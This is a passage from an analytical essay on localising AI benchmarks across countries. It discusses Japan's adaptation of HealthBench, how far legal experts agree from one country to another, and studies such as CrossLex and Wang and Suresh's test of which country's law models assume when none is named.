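| Adaptation to Japan | 335 |
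| General improvement, including repairs | 58 |
| Wording only | 231 |
| The classifying models disagreed | 148 |
| New criterion | 10 |
| No change | 240 |

Adaptations to Japan far outnumber general improvements. In cases where the conversations stayed the same, scores hardly changed on criteria that were only reworded. On the Japan-specific criteria, answers were penalised 7.1 percentage points less often than before. So localisation had an effect of its own, though its size is uncertain because the 148 disputed criteria could change the estimate. A cleaner test would add a third version that repairs the faults but keeps the foreign rules.

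The table also helps interpret the 2025 estimate. About a third of the criteria needed adapting to Japan, or at most 44% if every disputed criterion that might need it is included. The share across all of HealthBench is probably lower, because the team deliberately picked many cases that looked foreign. This fits the reading that the 39.1% described whole rubrics.

The repairs are one reason Hisada and colleagues advise against comparing scores on JHealthBench-L with scores on the English original. This seriously limits the middle view, whose main attraction was comparison between countries. The Japanese work shows that localisation gives fairer marks within Japan, but it does not establish measurement equivalence with HealthBench elsewhere. The unchanged criteria could be a starting point for establishing equivalence if they served as anchors, like those Dhar and colleagues used. If a model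 did equally well on the anchors in both countries but worse on the Japanese criteria, a specific weakness in Japanese practice would be more plausible.

### What would carry over to corporate law

Lawyers could copy most of the Japanese procedure. A model could draft a UK version of a Delaware rubric, citing the Takeover Code for each change. A UK specialist could then accept or rewrite the draft, and two colleagues could review the result without knowing who wrote what. Later editors could also use the citations to find which criteria to recheck when the law changes.

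The changes themselves would often go deeper. The table shows how some invented criteria for the poison pill task might fare.

| Delaware criterion | UK version |
|---|---|
| Finds in the documents where the company is incorporated | Keep |
| Calculates the bidder's current stake correctly | Keep |
| Names the Court of Chancery as the place to challenge the pill | Replace with the Takeover Panel |
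| States that the board may adopt the pill without a shareholder vote | Reverse |
| Assesses whether the trigger is reasonable in relation to the threat | Remove, or replace with advice on obtaining a vote |

The third row resembles replacing 192 with 119, since both countries have a body that does roughly the same job. The last two rows have fewer parallels in medicine, where chest pain is an emergency in every country and mainly the route to treatment differs. They also affect difficulty, because a lawyer writing a Delaware memo has to weigh the threat against the response, while much of the UK answer follows from a single rule. Equal scores on the two rubrics would therefore not show equal legal ability, even on identical facts. A publisher could use the first two criteria as anchors for comparing countries and report the local criteria separately.

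Adapting a benchmark between Delaware and England involves no translation, which makes the need for cultural adaptation easier to overlook. Beaton and colleagues list a new country with the same language as a case that needs it. The few foreign assumptions that the Japanese reviewers still found were hard to spot for a similar reason, because each draft criterion contained a Japanese term that made it look localised. A draft criterion for English law could sound British because it names the Takeover Panel, yet wrongly reward the board for defending its poison pill as a reasonable response.

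The Japanese team could also assume that the user's country determined the right answer, since a person with chest pain in Osaka needs a Japanese ambulance. That assumption doesn't always hold in corporate law. If a company in Osaka asks about a Delaware target's takeover defences, Delaware law still applies, so localising the criteria for Japan would introduce errors into a correct rubric.

An adapted benchmark keeps the original's choice of subjects. The Japanese physicians could add criteria to a case, but they worked only with conversations already in HealthBench. German lawyers adapting a Delaware benchmark would still have to write their own tasks on domination agreements, and would have no Delaware scores to compare the results with.

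## Do experts in different countries judge the same work differently?

Each of the three views depends on a guess about how much experts in different countries agree. A single shared benchmark works well if lawyers in Delaware, London and Frankfurt would grade most of an answer the same way, and separate benchmarks make more sense if they would not. Adapting a shared benchmark makes the most sense if they would disagree only on a few criteria that can be identified and rewritten. The different rules on poison pills aren't enough to show which view is right, because a rubric covers much besides the rule.

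No published study appears to have had lawyers from several countries mark the same work. The international studies of other experts are small, or they gave the experts in each country different material. Researchers know much more about how often experts within a single pool disagree, and they would have to distinguish any difference between countries from that disagreement.

### Disagreement within one pool

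Benchmark builders usually measure agreement between experts by having two or more of them mark some of the same answers. For PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts apply the rubrics of 101 tasks to answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hisada and colleagues had two physicians judge the same answers while reviewing the Japanese version of HealthBench. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalyses 60,896 verdicts that 186 physicians gave for the original HealthBench, about two for each item. For *LEXam* (2025), three experts with Swiss master's degrees marked 50 law exam answers.

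| Benchmark | What the experts decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Which of two pieces of work is better | 71%, with half credit for a tie against a preference |
| PRBench | Whether an answer meets a criterion | Kappa 0.59 |
| JHealthBench-L | Whether an answer meets a criterion | 75.6%, kappa 0.51 |
| HealthBench | Whether an answer meets a criterion | No split on 77.5% of items |
| LEXam | A mark from 0 to 10 | Weighted kappa 0.49, correlation 0.70 |

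These figures can't be ranked against each other. The percentages include agreement by chance, whereas Cohen's kappa corrects for it. HealthBench's physicians passed 77% of the items, so two physicians passing items at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²). Their 77.5% agreement is equivalent to a kappa of about 0.36. The Japanese physicians agreed slightly less often, but their kappa was higher, at 0.51, because chance agreement was only about 50%. The two groups marked different answers against different criteria, so the higher kappa doesn't show that Japanese physicians are more consistent than others.

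Agreement also depends on how good the answers are. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GDPval's graders agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a human's. On HealthBench, physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on the borderline ones. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, the original HealthBench paper reported agreement between physicians of 55% to 75%, depending on what was compared.

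How much examiners disagree depends partly on whether they have a scheme for awarding points. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 examiners marked each of 15 scripts. They had a model solution but no points scheme. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest marks for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average. In a different German exam, the spread was 5.25 points among examiners without a points scheme and 2.94 among those with one. Anyone comparing a German panel that had a scheme with a French panel that had none could easily mistake the effect of the scheme for a national difference.

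### What a difference between countries would look like

A convincing test needs several graders in each country to grade the same answers. A gap between the two countries' average grades suggests a national difference only if it is larger than individual differences between graders would produce by chance.

Suppose two panels mark the same set of answers out of 100. Within each country, the graders' own averages vary with a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of graders fall within 10 points of their national average. One panel averages 70 and the other 64. The uncertainty in that 6-point gap is

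standard error = 10 × √(1/n + 1/n), where n is the number of graders in each country

With five graders in each country, the standard error is 6.3, so the gap is smaller than one standard error and could easily be noise. With fifty, the standard error falls to 2.0 and the gap is three standard errors, which chance alone would produce about three times in a thousand. With five graders in each country, the gap would have to be nearly 15 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 6 points, researchers would need about 44 graders in each country.

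Collecting more answers doesn't make up for having too few graders. If five people mark a thousand answers each, the results measure those five people very precisely, but all five may happen to be strict. *ClinConsensus* (2026) comes close to the right design. Two independent groups of physicians marked the same 2,750 answers in Chinese, and each group gave 82,500 corresponding verdicts. If one group had practised in Beijing and the other in Singapore, the study would have tested for a country effect, but the strength of that test would have depended more on the number of physicians than on the number of verdicts.

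Even a real gap between countries may not matter much for a benchmark. In the example with a 6-point gap, a random grader from the stricter country would still be more generous than a random grader from the other country about a third of the time.

The instructions to graders can also create or remove a gap between countries. If the poison pill question omits where the company is incorporated, a Delaware lawyer and an English lawyer will each tend to apply their own law. If the rubric states the Delaware rule, as PRBench's criteria would, they will probably agree, but we would learn little about English standards from that.

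Researchers could separate these effects by having both panels mark the answers twice, first freely and then with a shared rubric. Any gap that the rubric removed would have come from the panels' own standards, while a remaining gap would suggest that one panel interprets the rubric more strictly.

### The closest international studies

In spring 2025, Brooks, Blankson and colleagues surveyed 52 physicians for *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions* (2026). Each physician ranked answers to three randomly chosen patients' questions from a medical forum on Reddit, with 1 as the best rank. Each question had one answer by a verified doctor, one by GPT-4 and one by Meta AI, and the physicians did not know which was which.

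The doctors' answers ranked last in every region, with an overall average rank of 2.53, compared with 1.63 for GPT-4 and 1.83 for Meta AI. This suggests that physicians in many places can notice a large difference in quality, or at least in polish.

The evidence on differences between regions is much weaker. GPT-4's average rank was 1.55 among the 25 physicians in North America and 1.91 among the eight in Asia. That gap would be only about two standard errors even if the rankings were independent, and they aren't, because each physician supplied three. The physicians also saw different questions. Brooks and colleagues ran no significance tests and called the regional results purely descriptive.

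They also report that Meta AI slightly led in Europe, but that result comes from one person. That person's average rank for Meta AI is 1.33 in the abstract and 1.67 in the main text. With three rankings, that is a difference of one place on one question.

A larger study covered 15 countries, but differences in its scores between countries could come from either the graders or the answers they graded. *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026) tested the free versions of eight chatbots on 30 subjects, each tied to one country, such as the National Health Service in the UK and the military dictatorship in Argentina. Experts who knew the region or the subject scored the answers from 1 to 5 for neutrality, factuality, balance and tone.

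Average scores were above 4.10 for the UK, Spain, Brazil, Canada and Egypt, and at or just below 3.88 for Indonesia, Argentina and Mexico. Dragomir and colleagues link the differences to how much material about each country is available, especially in English. That is plausible, but higher scores could also result from more generous experts or easier subjects. A British expert, for example, might have given the answers about the Argentine dictatorship a 4.3.

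If every expert had also scored the same few paragraphs, the researchers could have estimated how strict each expert was. Comparisons between chatbots are more reliable, because the same experts scored all eight on a given subject. The gap between chatbots, from 3.63 for Meta AI to 4.59 for Grok, was also about twice the gap between the two groups of countries.

An automated grader can't easily replace such anchors. In *HealMed*, medical experts and an automated grader scored the same answers on five-point scales in three languages. Their average scores never differed by more than 0.13 points in Thai, but in Japanese the grader's average was 1.04 points lower than the experts' for how well answers matched the reference. The Japanese experts may have been more generous than the Thai ones, or the grader may have been harsher on Japanese text. The answers also differed by language, so the scores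 aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

*ReXamine-Global* (Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues, 2024) collected 240 chest X-ray reports from six hospitals, one each in the United States, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan, Australia, Germany and Lebanon. The Taiwanese reports were full of abbreviations, while the American ones were longer and often had several subsections. GPT-4 rewrote each report in one standard style, then made a copy with a few deliberate errors. The study used seven automatic scoring methods to compare the flawed copy separately with the hospital's original and the rewritten version.

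The original and rewritten versions were meant to have the same medical content, so their scores should have matched. Six of the seven methods gave the flawed copy significantly better marks when its style matched, for all six hospitals. The exception used GPT-4. When a computer does the scoring, a difference in house style can therefore look like a difference in quality. Banerjee and colleagues can't say whether radiologists would make the same mistake, because only two physicians graded the reports, and they mostly graded different ones. The German reports had also been machine-translated, which accounts for part of their unusual style.

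### Lawyers and their firms

Nagl compares 19 studies of automated grading in law from countries including Brazil, China, Germany, Greece, Korea, Poland, Switzerland, Thailand and the United States. He doesn't report that any of them had lawyers from different countries mark the same answers. His search ran to October 2026 and covered sources in English and German, but it focused on automated grading, so it could have missed a study in which only people did the marking. Research unconnected with AI may have compared accountants and teachers across countries.

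The nearest legal evidence comes from regions within one country. According to Nagl, marks in the German state law exams differ between the federal states (*Länder*) that run them. Most of the law tested is the same throughout Germany, so differences in the law are unlikely to be the main reason. But the candidates also differ, and without examiners in Bavaria and Berlin marking the same scripts, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the marking.

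Comparisons between law firms are just as scarce. *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024) compared three groups of professionals who looked for problems in contracts. It measured agreement within each group with Cronbach's alpha, on which 1 means complete consistency. Senior lawyers scored 0.72, junior lawyers 0.77, and practitioners at outsourcing companies 1. The outsourced reviewers may have followed a common checklist, while the senior lawyers relied more on their own judgement.

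If so, a benchmark that recruited senior lawyers in London and outsourced reviewers in Manila would show a large difference in consistency that had little to do with Britain or the Philippines. The overall alpha, 0.92, was higher than the figure for either group of lawyers, but alpha normally rises when more graders are included, so this doesn't mean lawyers agree better with outsiders than with each other.

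### Different rules or different strictness

Experts in two countries may mark the same answer differently because they apply different rules or because they apply the same rule more or less strictly. These causes call for different remedies. The invented figures below show the share of graders in three countries who pass the same memo on each criterion.

| Criterion | Country A | Country B, with a different rule | Country C, with stricter graders |
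|---|---|---|---|
| States correctly whether shareholders must vote | 95% | 5% | 85% |
| Calculates the dilution correctly | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Explains the advice clearly | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Average | 88% | 58% | 78% |

Country B needs a new version of the first criterion, but the other two can stay. In Country C, rewriting the rubric to fit local law would achieve nothing, because the law is the same. Its graders need practice on shared examples, or the benchmark's publisher can adjust the scores for their strictness. If they are equally strict with every model, their strictness doesn't change the ranking. The average alone doesn't show which fix a country needs, since a country with extremely strict graders could also average 58%.

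HealthBench gives a rough idea of how much physicians vary in general strictness. Borgohain and Mariathas estimated that consistent differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. By their figures, physicians' pass rates for comparable criteria had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If physicians in one country were consistently stricter than the rest, that difference would be included in the 2.4%, so it is unlikely to be large.

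A further 15.8% of the variation came from some criteria being harder to meet than others. The remaining 81.8% was variation from case to case, which includes both differences in the quality of the answers and disagreements about them. It could include national disagreements over particular treatments, but the published data identify physicians only by anonymous numbers, so other researchers can't sort the verdicts by country. The 34 criteria in this analysis also cover broad matters such as emergency referrals and asking for missing context. National rules probably affect these less than they would affect a criterion that names a drug.

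Some disagreement arises because the question is unclear. When a HealthBench conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, the odds that physicians would disagree were about two and a half times as high as when nothing was uncertain. Genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. However, missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Naming the place of incorporation in a legal question might also remove some apparent national differences without any change to the grading criteria.

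A Thai study of company law shows that experts can agree on the rule and still give very different marks. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three bar examiners mark the same 15 answers under the official marking regulation. The examiners had also written the questions and model answers. One question asked when a company is bound by its director's actions. Three answers reached the correct conclusion but did not cite the decisive provision, section 1023/1, which is an exception that protects outsiders who act in good faith.

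| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 |

All three examiners accepted that the conclusions were correct. The regulation allows at most 1 point out of 10 for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning, and 7 or 8 if the reasoning is good. It doesn't specify which applies to an answer that omits the decisive section. Examiner A treated the omission as nearly fatal, while the others treated it as minor.

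On the other 12 answers, Examiner A averaged 5.5, while the other two examiners averaged 6.3 and 6.1, so A was only slightly stricter in general. Across all 15 answers, the panel's agreement was 0.36 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that also works for larger panels and numerical marks. Without the three disputed answers, alpha was 0.73. Both figures are uncertain because there are so few answers, but the cause of the disagreement is clear.

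All three examiners were Thai and had trained under the same system. If Examiner A had been the panel's only Malaysian, a reader could easily have concluded that Malaysian lawyers follow a different rule. The disagreement was concentrated on one criterion, as with Country B in the invented example, so a large gap of this kind isn't proof of different law. The researchers could tell this disagreement from a difference in law because they had the examiners' comments as well as their marks.

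### One score or a spread of scores

Akarajaradwong and colleagues argue that disagreement between qualified experts can be information about the task and not just noise. The examiners who gave the marks 1, 7 and 8 disagreed about whether one omission ruined the answer. Someone who saw only the average, 5.3, would think the answer was mediocre, but none of the examiners thought it was worth about 5. The average would be a reasonable summary if they had all been estimating the same quantity.

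Nagl explains that under German law on professional exams, an examiner may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate has argued for it consistently and with weighty reasons, even if the examiner prefers another. Competent lawyers can reach different answers within one legal system, so a benchmark that accepts only one answer may penalise good work even in its home country.

Averaging also affects which automated grader developers choose, because they often pick the model that agrees best with a panel's combined marks. This favours the majority's reading. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 26 models mark the same 15 answers. On the three disputed answers, 22 models scored in or near the range of examiners B and C, and none reproduced A's reading. The models agreed with each other much more than the examiners did, but only because nearly all of them scored similarly to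 B and C. In an international panel with eight American graders and two German ones, the German reading could be lost in the same way.

The reply is that a benchmark has to give a verdict. A law firm must choose a model, and a developer who uses rubrics in training must decide whether to reward an answer. If experts differ only in taste, averaging is a good way to reach that verdict. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors marked the same essays without a guide. The reliability of one professor's marks was 0.58, where 1 is perfect, but the reliability of the average of all 17 was 0.96. The standard formula for this improvement is

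reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of one grader and n is the number of graders. With r = 0.58, five professors would already reach 0.87. That is good enough for many comparisons between models, although it is still only consistency among American professors.

Experts can also reach a verdict by discussing their disagreements. Hisada and colleagues settled disagreements between physicians in a physician-led review, and used the results to check their automated graders. The best grader reached a kappa of 0.70 with the settled verdicts, compared with 0.51 between the physicians before the review. The grader was compared with verdicts from which the disagreements had been removed, while the physicians were compared with each other, so the higher kappa does not show that the grader was a better judge.

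A publisher can release both a verdict and a record of the disagreement. Hisada and colleagues released the earlier versions of their criteria with the physicians' reasons for changing them, so others can revisit a decision. A legal benchmark could publish its main score with each national panel's average and the spread within each panel, so that readers can see whether a 6-point gap came from five graders or fifty.

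How a disagreement is resolved should depend on its cause. If a Delaware panel and a London panel differ because each applied its own law, lawyers qualified in the law that governs the task should decide. Averaging "the board may adopt the poison pill" with "the board may not" would produce a score that is wrong in both places. If the panels apply the same law and one is stricter throughout, averaging their scores does little harm. In the Thai case, the examiners could decide how many points an answer loses for omitting the decisive section and add that to the marking scheme. The three answers would then get consistent marks, and the original 1, 7 and 8 would stay on record for anyone who wanted to dispute the deduction.

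## Do models lack local knowledge or assume the wrong country?

A model that gives wrong advice on German law may never have learned the German rule, or it may have learned it but applied an American one instead. More questions about German law will expose missing knowledge, but they may not expose a wrong assumption about the country, because such questions usually name Germany or quote a German statute. A model could answer 95% of them correctly and still give American rules to someone in Munich who doesn't mention their location, so testing for this assumption requires questions that leave out the country.

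A wrong answer alone often doesn't show whether a model lacks local knowledge or has assumed the wrong country. *TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 16,493 multiple-choice questions from official exams in Taiwan. In one question, a widowed parent gives one son NT$1.5 million to study abroad and the other NT$1.5 million to open a shop, then dies leaving NT$3 million. Taiwan's Civil Code treats the money for the shop as an advance on the inheritance, but not the money for study. The inheritance is therefore counted as NT$4.5 million, and the son who studied abroad receives half, NT$2.25 million.

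All 13 models got this wrong, and 11 of them answered 1.5 million, which is the result if both gifts count as advances or if neither does. A model could give this answer because it doesn't know the Taiwanese rule, or because it applied a rule from elsewhere that treats the two gifts alike.

### Rules that models have not learned

Some failures seem to come from a lack of local knowledge. Every model failed the same 290 Taiwanese questions, which drew on 149 different statutes, most of them obscure. One was the law on the organisation of the National Palace Museum, which a model is unlikely to confuse with a foreign statute. But these are less than 2% of the set, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered 81% of the questions correctly. It scored 89.4% on constitutional law and 78.1% on administrative law, which has many little-known statutes that change often.

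In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) took 100 legal problems from Reddit, removed clues to the country such as "DMV", and asked three models for the law relevant to each problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Two lawyers looked up the provisions the models cited and checked the models' summaries against them. They found errors in 45% of the answers for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Excluding minor errors, such as citing a neighbouring subsection, the rates were 24%, 37% and 46%.

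Each question named the city, so a wrong guess about the user's location can't easily explain the gap. Curran and colleagues suggest that models see fewer texts about smaller jurisdictions in training. In the Sydney answers, the models made errors in 39% of their summaries of the Fair Work Act, a federal law, and in all of their summaries of the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales. Some of the tenancy errors may still come from confusing one state's law with another's, since every Australian state has its own tenancy law. California law may also be easier to cite because a few large codes contain much of it; the models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles and 78 for London. All three models date from 2024, so the error rates themselves are out of date.

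### The same facts under three laws

Newer models seem to have learned the rules on common subjects in several countries. *CrossLex*, published in August 2026, tests this for China, California and Germany. It also tests jurisdiction binding, or attaching each legal conclusion to the legal system it belongs to.

One example is a 16-year-old who buys an online membership. Under Chinese law, the contract's validity may depend on whether a guardian ratifies it. In California, the minor may be able to cancel it. In Germany, it may need the consent of the minor's legal representative, before or after the purchase. A model that told a Californian family that the contract had no effect until the parents approved it would be stating a real rule from the wrong country.

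The *CrossLex* team chose 55 legal issues that arise in all three jurisdictions, from contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law. They varied the facts of each issue to make seven fact groups, or 385 in total, and kept out terms that would give away a country. A language model turned these into questions and wrote tempting wrong answers, some of which swap the countries' rules. The finished benchmark has 6,149 items in three tasks:

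- **One jurisdiction:** the question names a jurisdiction, and the model picks the right conclusion for it.
- **Joint answer:** each option gives a conclusion for all three jurisdictions, and the model picks the option that has all three right.
- **Matching:** the model receives a pool of conclusions and assigns one to each jurisdiction. An exact match requires all three to be right.

The table shows results for six large models. The last column is calculated from the separate matching scores for each country and assumes that those scores cover the same items. For example, GPT-5.6 failed 56 of every 100 items and made about 155 wrong matches, which is about 2.8 per failed item.

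| Model | One jurisdiction | Joint answer | Exact matching | Wrong matches per failed item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% | 1.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8% | 99.1% | 62.7% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 99.1% | 40.5% | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.8% | 86.6% | 30.4% | 2.4 |

The team concludes that models can find plausible answers but fail to connect them with the right legal system. If so, GPT-5.6 would be a risky choice for a memo comparing three countries, even though it makes almost no mistakes about any single country. But the way the team built and scored the benchmark weakens this conclusion.

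### Does the gap show confusion between countries?

The high scores on single jurisdictions come partly from a filter. The team kept an item only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all gave the same answer and cited consistent authorities. Two legally trained reviewers then checked each item. The filter removes questions on which strong models disagree, including those where one model gets a local rule right and another gets it wrong. So a score of 99.6% doesn't show that GPT-5.6 could correctly answer almost any question about the law in these places.

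Small models still have gaps in their knowledge. Qwen3-8B answered 94.8% of the Chinese questions correctly, 89.6% of the Californian ones and only 57.1% of the German ones. More German questions would help track that weakness.

The smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, scored 46.2% on the first task and 70.7% on the joint one, which should be harder because it requires three right conclusions instead of one. If the model had worked out each conclusion separately at its first-task rate, it would have got all three right only about 10% of the time. The answer options probably help, because a model that can identify the Chinese conclusion can rule out every option that gets China wrong without using any German law.

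Strong models can infer even more from the answer options. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) showed models only the four options for each question in a Ukrainian judges' exam. He first removed the items that Claude Haiku 4.5 could often guess. On the remaining items, GPT-5.6 still picked the right option 51.5% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing. Some wrong options in such exams contain phrases that would not appear in a statute, so a model can recognise the option that reads like real law.

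The matching task's format, by contrast, may make models look worse than they are. A model that confused California with Germany would get those two wrong and China right, but GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got nearly everything wrong on the items they failed. Their citation scores also fell by about half between the joint task and the matching task, from 39.3 to 18.7 for GPT-5.6 and from 49.7 to 24.4 for Gemini, while Claude's hardly changed. A drop of roughly this size would be expected if about half of the two models' answers were incomplete or unreadable to the scoring program.

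The low scores are even more surprising because an item entered the benchmark only if earlier versions of GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek agreed on it. The newer versions have the three lowest matching scores in the table. All three companies' models are unlikely to have lost legal knowledge between versions. A more plausible explanation is that the prompt or answer format changed after the filtering, though only the models' full answers could confirm this.

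Claude's results are probably a better guide to real confusion. It failed 13.1% of the matching items, compared with 1.3% of the joint ones. But the scores by country imply that at least two thirds of its failures involved a mistake about only one country, whereas swapping two countries' conclusions always produces two mistakes. In those cases, Claude may have used one country's conclusion for another as well, or chosen a wrong answer that belonged to none of them. Publishing which wrong conclusion a model chose would distinguish these errors.

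*CrossLex* doesn't cover company law, so it can't show whether a model would apply Delaware's rules on poison pills when advising a German board. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also released new models since August, so the matching scores may be out of date.

### Right answers with the wrong sources

The benchmark also checks whether models cite the right law. Its citation score, F1, combines the share of a model's citations that are right with the share of the required sources that it cites:

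F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an answer should cite two provisions, and a model cites three, one of which is right. Precision is 1/3 and recall is 1/2, so F1 is 0.4. Another measure, Grounded Joint, equals F1 if the model's answer is correct and zero otherwise.

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every question about a single jurisdiction correctly, but its citation score on that task was only 46.1 out of 100, compared with 60.0 for GPT-5.6 and 60.6 for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude had the highest average Grounded Joint score across the three tasks, at 52.1. Giving smaller models legal texts from a search improved their answers in some cases but raised their Grounded Joint scores only a little. Training them on the benchmark's own examples helped much more.

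A wrong citation may still come from the right country, so the low citation scores are not direct evidence that models confuse countries. The scoring may also be stricter than the filter was. An item survived the filter only if GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro cited acceptable sources for it, so their successors should score higher than 60 and 46. F1 falls with each missing or extra source, even though a lawyer might accept some of the extra ones.

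A model's answer can be right when its citation is wrong, and vice versa. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (Liao, 2026) tested four models on 238 questions from Taiwan's bar exam. The prompts didn't ask for citations, but the models usually gave them. In criminal law, 24% to 42% of responses, depending on the model, gave the correct answer without citing the governing provision. Another 15% to 22% cited the provision but gave the wrong answer.

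Liao then told the models that they could leave out an article number if they were unsure of it. On the civil law questions, three of the four almost stopped citing articles, but their accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, so their answers evidently didn't depend on stating the citations. Most of the models were small or older, however, and the scoring matched citations strictly against one approved provision, so it may have counted some valid alternatives as misses.

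A benchmark that scores only the conclusion will therefore pass answers that a lawyer couldn't rely on. A German board's lawyer who saw the right conclusion supported by a Delaware case would have good reason to distrust the rest of the memo. The position paper *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that, beyond confirming that a citation is real, evaluators should check whether the source supports the claim in the relevant jurisdiction and forum on the relevant date.

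### When nobody names the country

In all the tests so far, the jurisdiction was either stated or clear from the exam. Many real users don't specify one, so the model has to ask, give a general answer, or rely on a jurisdictional default, meaning the country whose rules it assumes.

For *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" and "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". None of the prompts named a country. They gave each prompt, in English and in Mandarin Chinese, to four models from American developers and three from Chinese developers.

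The researchers ran every prompt with no added instruction, with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and with an instruction to give only one answer. That produced 60 × 7 × 2 × 3 = 2,520 responses. A bilingual coder read them all without knowing which model wrote which, and recorded whether each response relied mainly on one country's rules, compared several countries or stayed general.

The table combines the results for the American and Chinese models.

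| Added instruction | English responses using US rules | Chinese responses using China's rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 51% |
| Helpful and concise | 25% | 45% |
| Only one answer | 74.5% | 53.3% |

The 74.5% therefore describes responses in English when models must give a single answer. Without that requirement, most English responses compared countries or explained general principles. In Chinese, about half the responses used China's rules without the requirement, and adding it made little difference.

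Which country's rules a model used by default depended more on the language than on where the model came from. When the models had to give one answer in English, Chinese models used US rules 81.1% of the time and American models 69.6%. All seven models used US rules more often in English than in Chinese, and the reverse was true of China's rules.

The language of a question is a poor guide to which country's law applies. A Chinese-speaking worker in Germany needs German employment rules, and a Frankfurt company that works in English must follow German company law. If a director there asks in English whether "our board" can block a takeover, a model that defaults to American law may answer under Delaware law. The director could miss the mistake because the answer would be fluent and correct for a Delaware company.

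The study has several limits. One person coded all the responses. A second person coded 150 of them and agreed on 125, with a kappa of 0.78, which is good but leaves some doubt about individual labels. The prompts are short phrases, whereas real users often mention a currency, an agency or a town that reveals the country. The study covered only two languages, so it can't show what happens in Spanish or Arabic, each of which is used in many legal systems. The companies that run the models may add hidden instructions, so the cause of the defaults remains unclear. The coding didn't check whether the rules in the responses were accurate, or whether anyone would have acted on them.

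The problem appears to be less common in everyday use. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) collected English questions that people had put to chatbots and had three models answer them. An automated grader failed an answer if it defaulted to American laws, institutions or norms when the question gave no sign of the country. About 9% of answers failed without web search and 13% with it. Many of the questions were about subjects such as health or relationships, where the country often makes little difference, so the rate for legal questions could be much higher.

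Web search gives a model access to current local law, but the model still has to choose which country's law to search for, and an English query that names no country may well return American pages. Of the three models that Ceron and colleagues tested, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite defaulted to the United States significantly less often with search switched on.

### What to add to local questions

A localised benchmark still needs questions on local subjects, such as Germany's domination agreements. It also needs some questions that don't name the jurisdiction, to detect when models assume the wrong country, and some that cover more than one jurisdiction, to detect binding errors, where a model attributes one jurisdiction's rule to another.

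Test writers can cover all of these by producing several versions of one set of facts. For the takeover example, they might look like this:

| Version | What the model learns about the company | What a mistake suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Named | The question calls it a German stock corporation | The model doesn't know the German rule |
| Implied | Only the attached articles of association show that it is German | The model overlooked the clue or relied on a default |
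| Unstated | Nothing shows where it is incorporated | The model assumed a country without saying so |
| Compared | The group has Delaware, English and German companies | The model attached a rule to the wrong company |

Comparing a model's scores on the two versions is more informative than either score alone. If it gets 90% right when the country is named and 60% when it is only implied, it knows the law in many of the cases it fails. Teaching it to check the documents for the country would probably help more than training it on more German legal text. If it gets 60% on both, it more likely lacks the knowledge. PRBench includes hints about jurisdiction, so few of its cases can show whether a model assumes the wrong country by default.

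When the task doesn't state a jurisdiction, no single rule is correct, so the rubric has to reward how the model handles the missing information. Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask for the location or start by saying which place its answer covers. An invented rubric might give 5 points for doing either, give 3 for explaining how the answer would change with the jurisdiction, and deduct 6 for presenting one country's rule as if it applied everywhere. A memo that assumes Delaware without saying so would score −6 out of a possible 8, or −0.75, however good its account of Delaware law.

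The model also has to ask the right question. *Intelligent Legal Assistant* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that has users select their location before it answers, then asks about other missing facts. That works for many everyday problems, but for a takeover defence the user's location could point to the wrong law, so the model should ask where the company is incorporated. The rubric should credit only a question whose answer would settle which law applies.

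Rewarding models for asking questions could also teach them to ask every time. The implied versions help prevent this, because a rubric can take points off when a model asks for something already in the documents. If the test has only one turn, the grader can accept a short answer that covers the likely jurisdictions separately. If it allows a second turn, a simulated client like those in *DLawBench* can supply the missing fact so the model can finish the memo.

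Finally, the language of the question should vary independently of the law. Some tasks on German companies should be in English, and some tasks on Delaware companies should be in German. If a model applies German law to German companies only when the question is in German, its choice of law depends on the language of the question. A benchmark that always paired German law with German questions would not detect this.

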